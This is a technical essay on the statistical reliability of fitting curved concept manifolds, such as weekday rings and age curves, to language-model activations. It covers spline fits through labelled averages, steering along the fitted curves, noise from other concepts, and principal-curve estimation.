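# Statistical reliability of fitting curved concept manifolds in neural activations

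## What is being fitted, and what would make a fit reliable

A concept manifold is a curve or surface inside a neural network along which the value of one concept changes, such as the day of the week, a person's age or the hue of a colour. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, have reported many such shapes. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, lists cases from language, image and genomic models and calls the evidence for curved structure "abundant and undeniable". But researchers observe only a finite number of points and draw a smooth curve or surface through them. They move along the drawn curve to change what the network does, or read positions off it to learn what the network is representing. Both uses assume that the curve is a property of the network rather than a product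 of the fitting.

### From directions to circles

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 numbers, so each activation is a point in 4,096-dimensional space.

In the simplest account, the linear representation hypothesis, a concept is represented in such a space by a straight direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the idea's appeal to a 2013 finding that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". One fixed vector therefore turns male words into female ones, and adding it to an activation should change the gender of what the model is talking about. Such interventions are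 called linear steering. The strong form of the hypothesis holds that networks represent every feature this way, and the weak form holds that they represent some features this way.

Days of the week fit a straight line badly because Monday and Sunday would sit at opposite ends. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days in a circle. The search used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They grouped directions that point in similar ways and isolated each group's contribution to the activations. They then scored 1,000 groups in GPT-2 by how hard each was to split into simpler parts, and the weekday group ranked ninth.

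Principal component analysis (PCA) rotates the axes so that the first lies along the direction in which the data vary most, the second along the direction of greatest remaining variation, and so on. Here, the first component tracked how strongly the group was active, and the days formed a ring in calendar order on the second and third components.

Engels and colleagues also intervened on rings of this kind in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Given a prompt such as "Two days from Monday is", they moved the activation's position on the circle to that of another day and set everything else in the activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. GPT-2 also has the ring but solves only 8 of the 49 weekday problems, so a model can have the shape without being able to do the arithmetic. The activations initially clustered at the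 corners of a heptagon, with nothing in between. Prompts such as "very late on Monday" then produced activations in the gaps, a little further towards Tuesday.

Why a circle at all? Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from the text that models learn from. How often two months occur near each other depends, to a good approximation, only on how far apart they are in the year. Put the normalised frequencies in a table with a row and a column for each month, and each row is the row above it shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any such table are sines and cosines. Word-embedding models, which learn one vector per word from co-occurrence alone, learn the leading eigenvectors of this table, and so the vector for a word at angle θ on the cycle has the coordinates

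(a₁ cos θ, a₁ sin θ, a₂ cos 2θ, a₂ sin 2θ, …).

The first pair traces a circle, and the later pairs add ripples to it. If co-occurrence decays exponentially with distance, with decay length σ, then for a finely divided cycle the amplitude aₙ of the nth pair is proportional to 1/√(1 + π²σ²n²). When σ is large, the second pair has about half the amplitude of the first, so the ring looks flat only in a plot that omits the ripples. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in large language models too. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries and derives a sphere for the positions of celestial objects.

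This explains how the words are arranged, but not what lies between them. We can evaluate the formula at any θ, but English has no word for the point halfway between Monday and Tuesday, and the table of frequencies has no row for it.

The same ambiguity appears in the formal definition that Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) give in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. They define a feature as a metric space, which is a set Z of possible values together with a distance between them. They hypothesize that a continuous, one-to-one map φ sends each value to a direction in activation space. The representation manifold is the image M = φ(Z), the set of all directions that these values produce. If Z is closed and bounded, M must have the same topology as Z. An interval of years therefore gives a curve, a cycle of dates gives a loop, and a set of m separate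 values gives m separate points. The definition leaves the choice of Z to the researcher, who could treat "weekday" as a continuous cycle of time, which gives a loop, or as a list of seven names, which gives seven points and no curve to fit. In a footnote to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) describe the word "manifold" as partly convention and "partly hope".

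### The sampling model

Suppose there is a curve. Statisticians would describe the data as

y = g(t) + ε,

where y is an activation, t the value of the concept in that prompt, g the function that sends each value to its point on the curve, and ε whatever remains. All three terms on the right need more care here than in a textbook.

The value t depends on what the researcher chooses to label. In the prompt "What day is two days after Monday?", t could be the day in the question (Monday) or the day in the answer (Wednesday). *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) uses the answer.

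Each point on the curve g is usually an average. For example, g(Wednesday) is the mean activation over all prompts of a chosen kind whose value is Wednesday. A different kind of prompt may give a different curve. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, show how much two kinds can differ. The model puts 74% of its next-token probability on the seven day names at the answer position of weekday arithmetic questions, but 2% at the end of sentences like "On Monday, she missed her train." Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about a linear representation is well defined only relative to a model, a location in it, a definition of the feature and a dataset. The same holds for a claim about a curve, so "the true curve" is shorthand for the curve relative to all four.

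The term ε is the most likely to mislead, because most of it is the effect of the rest of the prompt. It contains hardly any measurement error, since running the same prompt twice gives the same activation up to rounding. Bhalla and colleagues model an activation as a sum of points from many manifolds, a few of which are active at any time. In this model, the noise around the weekday curve is the signal from every other concept in the sentence. They offer the model as a working abstraction and do not insist that real networks obey it.

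Gupta and colleagues took 32,799 excerpts of web text, each ending in the name of a weekday, and projected the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at layer 28 onto the plane of the weekday ring. Activations for the same day scattered around their average by 0.65 ring radii (root mean square), compared with a spacing of 0.90 radii between neighbouring days. When they replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven versions, the scatter fell to 0.23 radii. About seven eighths of the original variance therefore came from the preceding text shifting all seven days alike.

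Such noise is not independent across coordinates, and it is much larger in some directions than in others. In a set of prompts that paired a clock time with a day, Gupta and colleagues found that the direction of greatest variation, with 19.5% of the total variance, followed the hour. The two directions of the weekday ring held 13.5% and 11.5%. For a weekday fit, the hour is noise, but PCA ranks it ahead of both weekday directions because it orders directions by variance.

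Prompt design matters for the same reason. If a researcher puts all seven days through the same sentences, any shift the sentences cause is shared, so it moves the whole ring without changing its shape. If each day appears in different sentences, as in natural text, the shifts differ between days and distort the ring unless there are enough samples to average them out.

Most of the statistical theory assumes milder noise. Genovese, Perone-Pacifico and colleagues (2010), in *Minimax Manifold Estimation*, use the same model but assume that the noise is perpendicular to the manifold and spread evenly up to a fixed limit. They call this assumption critical and warn that other noise leads to quite different rates of error. *Manifold estimation and singular deconvolution under Hausdorff loss* (2011) extends the work to clutter (stray points unrelated to the manifold) and additive noise. Additive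 noise comes closest to the situation in a language model, although the noise there is a sum of other concepts' curves, which is unusual.

### Dimension, reach and distance

The ambient dimension D is the number of coordinates in the space where the fit takes place. It is 4,096 for a full layer of Llama 3.1 8B and 64 in the work of Wurgaft and colleagues, who first reduce the activations by PCA. The intrinsic dimension d is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the manifold. It is 1 for the weekday ring and 2 for the surface on which Bhalla and colleagues find colours, where hue and lightness vary separately. The seven weekday averages span at most six dimensions around their common centre, however large D is, so the ring can bend out of the plane in which people usually draw it, and Modell and colleagues observed that it does.

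A manifold is harder to fit when it bends sharply or nearly runs into itself. The reach captures both in one number. *Estimating the Reach of a Manifold* (Aamari, Kim and colleagues, 2017) defines it as the largest distance from the manifold within which every point of the surrounding space has a unique nearest point on the manifold. A straight line has infinite reach. A circle's reach is its radius, because the centre is equally near to every point on the circle. A hairpin has a small reach, and so does a long, gentle curve whose ends almost touch.

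When noise moves samples further from the curve than its reach, it is no longer clear which part of the curve they came from. *Non-Parametric Estimation of Manifolds from Noisy Data* (2021) therefore limits its analysis to noise bounded by the reach. A scatter of 0.65 radii around a ring whose reach is about one radius leaves little margin, and the 0.65 figure counts only scatter within the plane.

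Statisticians mostly use the Hausdorff distance to measure how far an estimated curve is from the true one. *Minimax adaptive estimation in manifold inference* (2020) defines it as the largest distance from any point on either curve to the nearest point on the other. If the true curve is a circle of radius 1 and the estimate is exactly half of it, every estimated point lies on the true curve, but the middle of the missing half is 1.41 from the nearest estimated point, so the Hausdorff distance is 1.41.

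The measure compares sets of points without their labels, so a ring with Tuesday and Friday exchanged still gets a perfect score. It also barely distinguishes a curve from straight lines joining points along it. A regular heptagon lies within 0.10 radii of the circle through its corners, which is less than half the scatter left in the weekday data after Gupta and colleagues remove the shared shift.

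### Fitting with and without labels

In a labelled fit, the researcher knows t for every sample. Wurgaft and colleagues average the activations for each day of the week into a centroid, then run a cubic spline through the seven centroids in calendar order. A cubic spline is a chain of cubic polynomials whose slopes and curvatures match where they meet. The centroids are its knots, the points it must pass through, and the rest of the curve is interpolated between them.

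The researcher also supplies the order of the days, and a spline would run just as smoothly through them in any order. Gupta and colleagues therefore checked that the shortest closed tour of the centroids visits the days in calendar order. There are 360 possible tours, so this would rarely happen by chance.

An unlabelled fit must infer both the manifold's shape and each sample's place on it from the samples' positions alone. This is much harder when the noise comes from other concepts, because the positions don't show which variation comes from the weekday, say, and which from the hour. Many concepts, such as sycophancy, can only be fitted this way because they have no agreed, ordered list of values to use as labels.

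### Four meanings of "reliable"

Statisticians ask whether a fit is accurate, meaning that the estimated curve is close to the true one. A fit is repeatable if new samples produce about the same curve, whether those samples come from new prompts of the same kind or from a different kind of prompt. A repeatable fit can still be inaccurate. For example, a method that smooths too much can shrink every ring by the same amount each time.

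Whether a fitted curve is meaningful between samples depends on what the network does with an activation halfway along an arc, and on whether any text produces such an activation. Accuracy at the knots and repeatability are not evidence of either.

Finally, whether a fit is good enough depends on its use. Steering from Monday to Tuesday may need little more than accurate estimates of the two centroids. Monitoring has to place a single activation on the curve, and fitting the curve to more samples does not reduce the noise in that activation.

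Three views of these shapes answer the four questions differently. Wurgaft and colleagues fit a spline through labelled averages. Steering along it changes the output smoothly, which they take as evidence that the model uses the fitted structure, including the arcs between the averages. Others want to find the shape without labels, arguing that a curve through hand-picked averages can show only what the researcher already knew to look for. Bhalla and colleagues search for manifolds this way, and Wurgaft and colleagues list an unsupervised fit among the things their method still lacks. Gupta and colleagues hold that the weekday curve merely joins seven separate states. If they are right, one could estimate the arc from Monday to Tuesday to any precision and recover it from every new sample, but it would still pass through activations that ordinary text does not produce.

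## The view that a spline through labelled averages recovers the model's geometry

Put boldly, Wurgaft and colleagues' position is that a smooth curve through the average activations for each value of a concept recovers the shape that the model computes with. They support this by fitting a second curve to the model's outputs and checking whether moving along either curve produces movement along the other, rather than by how tidy the first curve looks. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a shorter account by the same team, explains that a match would matter because the two shapes "need not align at all", since a path through activation space could just as well produce unrelated changes in the output.

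### From 49 questions to a closed curve

Wurgaft and colleagues give Llama 3.1 8B sets of templated questions. The weekday set combines seven days with seven increments ("What day is four days after Monday?") for 49 prompts. There are 84 prompts for months, 48 for letters and 909 for ages. The age prompts ask for Bob's age, given Alice's age and the difference between their ages. For each prompt, they record the layer 28 activation at the last token before the answer, and they group the prompts by correct answer.

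PCA then reduces each activation from 4,096 numbers to 64. This loses nothing for the 49 weekday activations, which span at most 48 dimensions around their mean, or for the 48 letter activations. It can discard variation only in the larger sets for months and ages.

Each weekday centroid is the mean of seven activations, and each letter centroid is the mean of two, which matters for the later question of sample size. Averaging also merges systematic differences. When Wurgaft and colleagues gave the larger Llama 3.1 70B increments from 1 to 20 and averaged small and large increments separately, they found four rings stacked into a rough cylinder, with the model less certain of its answer on each successive ring. A single weekday ring therefore averages over whichever increments the researcher included.

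Between the knots uᵢ and uᵢ₊₁, the cubic spline through the centroids has the form

s(u) = aᵢ + bᵢ(u − uᵢ) + pᵢ(u − uᵢ)² + qᵢ(u − uᵢ)³,

where u is the position along the curve. Each coefficient here is a list of 64 numbers, one per dimension, and aᵢ is simply the i-th centroid. The curve has to reach the next centroid, and its slopes and second derivatives have to agree at every knot. These requirements leave two conditions open, which concern the ends. Letters and ages get a natural spline, which the lecture notes *Spline Smoothing* define as one that is straight beyond its end knots. Its second derivative is therefore zero at both ends. Days and months get a periodic spline, which runs back into its own beginning with the same slope and second derivative.

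Fitting the spline also requires choosing where the knots sit along u. For letters and ages, Wurgaft and colleagues use the position in the sequence. For days and months, they use each centroid's angle in the plane of the first two principal components, so the calendar order comes from the activations rather than being entered by hand. This is an advantage, but the method works only if those two components capture the ring. In the prompts that paired a clock time with a day, the first component tracked the hour, so the angle would have mixed hour with weekday. Gupta and colleagues, who rebuilt the weekday curve to test it, skip PCA and space the seven knots evenly. A spline's path between its knots depends on their spacing, so the two methods can give different arcs through the same seven points.

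Bhalla and colleagues sort prompts into five to ten bins by the value of a concept, such as temperature, and join the bin averages with straight segments instead of a spline.

For a concept with two coordinates, Wurgaft and colleagues use a thin-plate spline. This is the surface f(x, z) that passes through all the centroids with the least total bending, measured by

∬ [(∂²f/∂x²)² + 2(∂²f/∂x∂z)² + (∂²f/∂z²)²] dx dz.

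In their artificial test case, they assign nouns such as "film" and "rain" to the nodes of a 5 × 5 grid and show the model a 2,048-word random walk over it. The model's activations come to reflect the grid, and its predictions favour the current word's neighbours on the grid. The fitted surface passes through the average activation for each node, with the node's row and column as coordinates. Moving along one coordinate shifted the model's predicted position in that direction and barely affected the other coordinate. No training text makes "film" a neighbour of "rain", so a model can evidently build such a geometry from a single prompt.

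### How errors in the averages reach the curve

Because the spline passes through every centroid, its error at a knot equals the error of that centroid. Elsewhere the curve is a weighted sum of the centroids, with weights that depend only on where the knots are. For seven evenly spaced days, the point halfway between Wednesday and Thursday is 0.60 times each of those two centroids, minus 0.13 times each of Tuesday's and Friday's, plus small contributions from the other three. If the seven errors are independent and have equal variance, the error variance halfway between adjacent knots is still 76% of its value at a knot, so the curve can look smooth and still contain most of the noise in the centroids.

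A smoothing spline does remove some of it. Shalizi (2024), in *Splines*, defines it as the function m that minimizes

(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − m(xᵢ))² + λ ∫ (m″(x))² dx.

The sum measures how far the curve is from the data, the integral measures how much it bends, and λ sets the penalty on bending. The solution approaches the interpolating spline as λ falls to zero and a straight line as λ grows without limit. A larger λ makes the curve less sensitive to noise but more biased. Analysts usually choose λ by cross-validation, in which they leave out some of the points, fit the curve to the rest, and keep the λ whose curve best predicts the omitted points.

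On a finely sampled ring, with λ in suitable units, the smoothing penalty multiplies the nth pair of sine and cosine coordinates by 1/(1 + λn⁴). A λ of 0.05 therefore shrinks the basic circle (n = 1) by 5% and the first ripple (n = 2) by 44%. If Karkada and colleagues are right that the ripples come from the statistics of text, smoothing removes real structure along with the noise.

Wurgaft and colleagues apply no smoothing penalty to their language-model fits. Seven centroids provide little data for choosing its weight, λ. Omitting the penalty avoids shrinking the ring, but it also means the curve can be no more accurate than the averages it is fitted to.

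### Distances along the two curves

The output curve needs one extra step because its points have to be probability distributions. For each prompt, Wurgaft and colleagues take the model's probabilities for the seven day names and put everything else into an "other" category. They average these distributions by correct answer and take the square root of each probability. Since the probabilities sum to one, the square roots form a point on a sphere of radius one, and the straight distance between two such points, divided by √2, is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, the Hellinger distance:

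d(p, q) = (1/√2) ‖√p − √q‖.

A spline drawn directly through points on a sphere would leave the sphere between them. The method therefore projects the points onto a flat plane that touches the sphere near their average and fits the spline there. It then wraps the spline back onto the sphere and squares the coordinates. The seven average outputs also form a loop in calendar order, because the model puts most of its probability on the correct day and much of the rest on that day's neighbours.

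The table gives the main results for the four tasks. Each cell lists the figure for the curved path first, then the figure for the straight path.

| Task | Centroids | Correlation with distances on the output curve | Energy of steered outputs (lower is more natural) | R² of behaviour-optimised path / straight line with the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 7 | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.42 |
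| Months | 12 | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 | 0.75 / 0.32 |
| Letters | 24 | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 | 0.78 / 0.23 |
| Ages | 91 | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 | 0.47 / 0.24 |

The correlations measure how well the distance between two points on the activation curve predicts the distance between their counterparts on the output curve. Distances along the activation curve predict output distances almost perfectly in three of the four tasks, and straight-line distances do worse in all four.

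These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because lengths along an ordered curve add up. If two open curves visit the same 91 ages in the same order, and their steps vary independently of each other by half the average step, the distances along them would still correlate at about 0.98. Noise in the centroids wouldn't lower the correlation much either, since it lengthens every step by a similar amount. In the weekday comparison, 84 of the 91 points on each curve are interpolated from that curve's seven centroids. The correlations are good evidence that activations and outputs share an order and a roughly even spacing, but they provide almost no information about the arcs between centroids.

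On a flat, evenly spaced circle, straight-line distance would correlate with distance along the circle at 0.98. The observed correlations are lower, at 0.89 for weekdays and 0.53 for months. This suggests that these rings bend well out of any plane, or that errors in the averages push the points apart in many directions, but the correlations alone don't show which.

### Steering along the curve, and back again

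The steering experiments are stronger evidence because they intervene on the model. For a pair such as Tuesday and Friday, Wurgaft and colleagues place 50 points along the spline from one centroid to the other and 50 along the straight line. They substitute each point for the model's activation, let the model finish its computation, and average the output over 16 prompts. Along the spline, probability moves from Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday to Friday. Along the straight line, it tends to jump directly from Tuesday to Friday, and unrelated tokens sometimes gain probability in the middle.

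To put a number on this, they measure how far each output is from the nearest point q on the output curve, using

−log Σᵢ √pᵢ √qᵢ,

which is zero when the distributions p and q are identical, and add up the 50 values. They call the total the energy of the path. It is lower for the spline in every task, by a factor of 2.8 on average.

An energy of 0.34 over 50 points is a small departure, equivalent to putting about 1% of the probability at every point on tokens that the nearest natural output excludes. The straight weekday path corresponds to about 4%, though the departure is probably concentrated in the middle of the path. For ages, the figures are 19% and 42%, so even the better path produces outputs noticeably different from the model's usual ones.

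The comparison might have been biased because linear steering replaces the whole activation, while manifold steering replaces only its 64 PCA components and leaves the rest unchanged. This difference disappears for weekdays and letters, because the PCA components contain everything in those prompts' activations. The spline's advantage is 2.7-fold for weekdays and 2.9-fold for letters, similar to 3.0-fold for months and 2.6-fold for ages, so the mismatch does not explain the result.

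A harder problem is the choice of baseline. Wurgaft and colleagues compare the spline only with a single straight line. Between Tuesday and Friday, the spline passes through the Wednesday and Thursday centroids and the line does not, so the spline's advantage could come from its curvature or merely from passing through those two centroids. Joining all four centroids with straight segments, as Bhalla and colleagues do, would show which. Wurgaft and colleagues also judge the paths against another spline, drawn through average outputs, which they describe as a tractable proxy for the model's natural behaviour.

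The reverse test starts from behaviour and searches for activations that produce 20 target distributions along the output curve. The search starts with the straight line between the two centroids and adjusts a path with ten control points until the outputs match, without using the fitted activation curve. The resulting paths resemble the fitted curve much more than the straight line does. For weekdays, their R² is 0.77, against 0.42 for the straight line, where 1 would mean that the path lies exactly on the fitted curve.

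This is the best evidence for the view, since nothing in the search refers to the shape of the activations. But some features of the set-up make agreement more likely. The path is smooth by construction. The R² counts only the directions in which the fitted curve extends, so a path can stray in other directions without lowering it. For months, letters and ages, the search also penalises points whose distance from the origin differs from that of the endpoints, which may favour an arc over a chord, although weekdays do about as well without the penalty. The targets also include each intermediate day in turn. An activation that makes the model answer "Wednesday" is likely to resemble the average Wednesday activation, so some agreement near the knots is expected.

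Wurgaft and colleagues chose a late layer so that the geometry would be fully formed. The sceptics' case below covers how much the smooth behaviour depends on that choice.

Another experiment used a small video model trained to predict the next frame of a car rocking up a hill. The concept is the car's position, which really is continuous, and the spline is fitted with some smoothing to averages over 100 position bins. Steering along the spline moves the car smoothly up the hill in the decoded frames, while steering along the straight path produces a blurred car and then a jump. The frames are better evidence than the accompanying correlation of 0.99, because the "output" distribution over positions is computed from the activation's distance to points on the fitted curve, so its agreement with that curve is partly built in.

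### What the error bars cover

Wurgaft and colleagues report weekday energies of 0.34 ± 0.03 and 0.93 ± 0.11, with p < 0.001 for every comparison. The ± is the standard error across pairs of start and end values. The 42 weekday pairs all come from the same seven centroids and the same fitted curve, and each arc appears once in each direction. A small standard error means that the spline beats the straight line fairly consistently across pairs. It doesn't measure how much the curve would move if someone fitted it again, and the paper reports no refit.

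The usual remedy, resampling the data to put error bands around the spline, takes little compute. Shalizi draws a new sample of the same size with replacement, refits the spline, and repeats this 1,000 times, which took 45 seconds on a laptop for some 5,500 days of stock returns. For weekdays, however, the template allows only 49 prompts, all of which are already used. Resampling them would show how much the curve depends on particular combinations of day and increment, but testing whether it depends on the template would require new wordings.

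### A concept with known values in between

There is no agreed output for a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday, so nobody can check the model's output there. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) chose a concept without this problem. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely match that distribution, which reveals the mean and spread it has inferred. They varied the mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, kept the standard deviation at 100, and fitted a spline through the centroids.

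They then steered from a mean of 300 towards 700. On the straight path, the spread had grown far beyond 100 by the time the predicted mean reached 500. Along the spline, the mean moved while the spread stayed close to 100. Using the straight path to change only the predicted mean would therefore also make the prediction less certain. This finding is more useful than smooth transitions between weekdays because it identifies a specific side effect and a way to avoid it.

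The mean of 500 is one of the knots, so the success there shows that the average activation for 500 produces the right output, but it doesn't test interpolation. Sarfati and colleagues come closer to testing it with linear probes, simple classifiers that recognise each mean from the activations. They could approximate the probe for 350 from the probes for 300 and 400, without training it. This supports a continuous code for the mean, at least for reading it out.

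Another of their experiments complicates the idea that the straight path is unnatural. When the numbers in the prompt switch from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's predicted mean adjusts quickly, but its predicted spread jumps and takes about 300 tokens to settle. So even without steering, the model passes through wide distributions and leaves the curve on which the spread is 100. The fitted curve describes settled beliefs. It is a good route for holding the spread fixed, but it doesn't describe well how the model moves from one belief to another.

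Sarfati and colleagues also found that adding two curves did not reproduce the shape of a surface. They fitted one spline for the mean and one for the spread, added the two displacements, and compared the result with the true centroids for combinations of mean and spread. Fitting a surface therefore requires centroids across its whole extent. Nine means and nine spreads require 81 averages, compared with 17 for two curves that cross.

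### Two other ways to use the labels

A spline goes wherever the averages are, so the fit cannot fail. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, use a method that can. They specify a shape in advance and measure how well the activations fit it. To test whether calendar dates form a circle, they give each date a label y between 0 and 1 and compute the distance d that any two dates would have on a circle:

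d(yᵢ, yⱼ) = 2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ)), with δ = |yᵢ − yⱼ|.

They then find the linear map W, from the activations x to three dimensions, that minimizes

Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)²

over all pairs. Other formulas for d stand for a line, a logarithmic line, a semicircle or a set of separate clusters. The score, called stress, is the squared mismatch between actual and required distances on prompts that the fit did not use, divided by the sum of the squared required distances.

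Tiblias and colleagues found that a circle fitted dates best in all five instruction-tuned models they tested. When the same sentences about birthdays ended in a question about seasons, and seasons replaced dates as the labels, separate clusters fitted best. This is consistent with their conclusion that models reshape the geometry to suit the question. But the labels changed along with the question, so the comparison does not isolate a change in the activations. They also tested whether the model relies on the subspace their method found. Adding noise to just two of that subspace's dimensions lowered the model's accuracy, whereas adding noise to fewer than 100 random dimensions had no detectable effect.

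Their statistical checks go further than those of Wurgaft and colleagues. They repeated a tenfold cross-validation five times, then added 500 bootstrap resamples because the scores of competing shapes were so close that ties remained. Shuffling the labels for one task raised the stress from 0.11 to 0.63, so the method does not fit its shape equally well to any labelling. But low stress means only that some linear projection of the activations looks like a circle. A curve that bends through many dimensions can look like a circle in one projection and a semicircle in another, which may be why the scores are so close. The method also chooses only between shapes that the researcher has listed, and it does not produce a path to steer along.

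Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, addresses the noise that comes from other concepts. The model of the data is x = φ(z) + η(ξ), where z is the concept value, φ(z) its point on the manifold, and η(ξ) the contribution of everything else in the text. Averaging x for each z gives φ(z) plus a constant, but it takes many samples per value to do so accurately, and most release dates or map coordinates occur only once or twice. Modell instead looks for a smooth function f of the concept and a linear function of the activation that agree as closely as possible, by minimizing

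Σᵢ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ_w‖w‖² + λ_f ∫ f″(z)² dz.

The function f must have mean zero and variance one, because otherwise f = 0 would be the optimal solution. The procedure then finds further functions, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. A regression finds the direction uₖ in activation space that corresponds to each fₖ, and the estimated manifold is φ̂(z) = u₁f₁(z) + … + u_d f_d(z). The directions w can avoid variation unrelated to the concept, and the data determine how much to smooth.

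Modell applied this to 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, using half to fit the manifold and half to test it. After a rotation that makes them easier to interpret, the five leading functions in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B roughly pick out decades. On the test half, the activations predict these functions with an R² between 0.34 and 0.44, so the shape of the average is much clearer than the position of any one work on it.

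Adding 100 times φ̂(z) to a title's activation shifted the model's answers towards the target year, with some success, in layers up to about 15, but had no effect from layer 20. By the paper's definitions, a vector of that size puts the steered activations far beyond the fitted curve. The experiment therefore supports the ordering of directions by year more than the exact position of the curve.

The method also assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the text. Disco songs, for example, cluster in the 1970s, so whatever the model represents about disco will end up in the curve for time. Modell says the method may need tens of thousands of examples for the largest current models, and suggests running PCA first on smaller datasets.

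### What the researcher supplies

Any such fit depends on the labels, prompts and layer, and on the researcher's choice of a line, a loop or a surface to represent the concept. Wurgaft and colleagues inferred the order of days and months from the activations but chose a closed curve for both. For letters, ages and the word grids, they also supplied the coordinates. A periodic spline through the 91 ages would have closed just as smoothly, with an arc from 100 back to 10 that only the researcher's knowledge of ages rules out.

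Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge how much their results depend on the simplicity of their tasks. The answer to each question is a value of the concept, so the next token directly reflects the geometry. They wrote the prompts from templates, which isolates one concept, and they say that harder cases will require isolating concepts in ordinary text. They have not tried steering refusal, sycophancy or persuasion, where the effect would be spread over whole sentences, and they leave open whether a manifold is the right object for such concepts. They also have not steered an intermediate quantity that the model computes to reach an answer, which they consider the more interesting kind of control.

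## Finding the middle of an unlabelled cloud with principal curves and density ridges

All of these fits start from labels that the researcher supplies. Since the 1980s, statisticians have also developed ways to find a curve through the middle of an unlabelled cloud of points. Such a curve could reveal variation that nobody had thought to label.

"Middle" has two main definitions. A principal curve passes through local averages of the data, while a density ridge follows the crest along which the data are densest. When the data are noisy, the two curves differ from each other and from the curve that generated the data.

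### Self-consistent curves

The first principal component of a cloud is the straight line with the smallest average squared distance to the data. If the cloud is elliptical, each point on this line is also the average of all the data that project onto it. Hastie and Stuetzle (1989), in *Principal Curves*, extended this second property to curves. Write t_f(x) for the position on a curve f that lies nearest to x. A smooth curve that does not cross itself is a principal curve if, for every position t,

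f(t) = E[X | t_f(X) = t].

This condition, self-consistency, is circular because the curve determines which samples to average at each position, and those averages determine the curve. Hastie and Stuetzle's algorithm therefore alternates between two steps, starting from the first principal component. It projects each sample onto the current curve and records its position, then smooths each coordinate of the samples against those positions to get a new curve. It repeats both steps until the average squared distance from the samples to the curve stops changing. The algorithm smooths because usually only one sample projects to any exact position, so an average taken there would just be that sample.

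When the data form a ring, the fitted curve depends on the starting curve. If the noise is perfectly symmetric, the circle is self-consistent, but so is every straight line through the centre, because the data that project to any position on the line lie symmetrically on either side of it. The algorithm starts on such a line, so with unlimited data it would stop at once and return ordinary PCA, even though a line leaves half the variance of a noise-free ring unexplained and the circle leaves none. The standard R package, princurve, documented in *Fit a Principal Curve in Arbitrary Dimension*, starts from a circle instead if the user asks for a closed curve. The user therefore still chooses between a line and a loop, much as Wurgaft and colleagues did when they chose a periodic spline.

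### Two biases on a noisy circle

Place samples evenly around a circle of radius ρ and add noise with standard deviation σ in each direction. A sample that starts at (ρ, 0) ends up at (ρ + e₁, e₂), and its distance from the centre is

√((ρ + e₁)² + e₂²) ≈ ρ + e₁ + e₂²/(2ρ).

The term e₁ averages to zero, but e₂² averages to σ². Sideways noise moves a sample along the tangent, which lies outside the circle, so the data that project to any one position have an average radius of about ρ + σ²/(2ρ). The principal curve is therefore a circle that is slightly too large. Collecting more data does not correct this, because the principal curve is defined as this larger circle even when the data are unlimited.

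Smoothing has the opposite effect and pulls the estimate inward. The algorithm estimates the average at each position from samples along an arc, and their average lies inside the arc. For an arc of angle θ, its distance from the centre of the circle is sin(θ/2)/(θ/2) times the radius. Repeating the procedure does not compound the shrinkage, because each round averages the original samples rather than the previous estimate.

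If σ is a quarter of the radius, noise enlarges the circle by 3.1%, and averaging over 14% of the circumference shrinks it by about the same amount. When σ is small compared with the radius, the two biases cancel if the averaging arc is about 3.5σ long, whatever the radius. A researcher would have to know σ to use this rule, and noise is hard to tell from the curve in an unlabelled cloud. For closed curves, princurve applies a bias correction after each round.

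A labelled average has neither bias. If the researcher knows which position on the circle each sample came from, e₁ and e₂ both average to zero at each position, so the average lies on the circle. The outward bias arises because an unlabelled method assigns each sample to the nearest position on the curve, which may not be the position it came from.

### A limit on length

Hastie and Stuetzle's definition does not guarantee that a given cloud has a principal curve. *Learning and Design of Principal Curves* (Kégl, Krzyzak and colleagues, 2000) reported that mathematicians had proved existence only for special cases, such as radially symmetric densities and uniform densities on a rectangle or an annulus. Nobody had proved that Hastie and Stuetzle's algorithm converges or knew how it behaves when no principal curve exists, although extensive tests had revealed no problems.

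A principal curve can't usefully be defined as the curve with the smallest average squared distance to the data, because a long enough curve can pass as close as we like to every point. Self-consistent curves avoid this problem only because they are critical points of the squared distance, meaning that a small smooth change to the curve has no first-order effect on it. *Principal Curves in Metric Spaces and the Space of Probability Measures* (Warren, Afanassiev et al., 2025) recounts the earlier finding that these critical points are all saddle points, never minima. A rapid wiggle brings the curve closer to points on both sides of it, including points not used in the fit. Cross-validation, the usual way to choose the amount of smoothing in a labelled fit, therefore fails here because it would keep favouring the wiggles.

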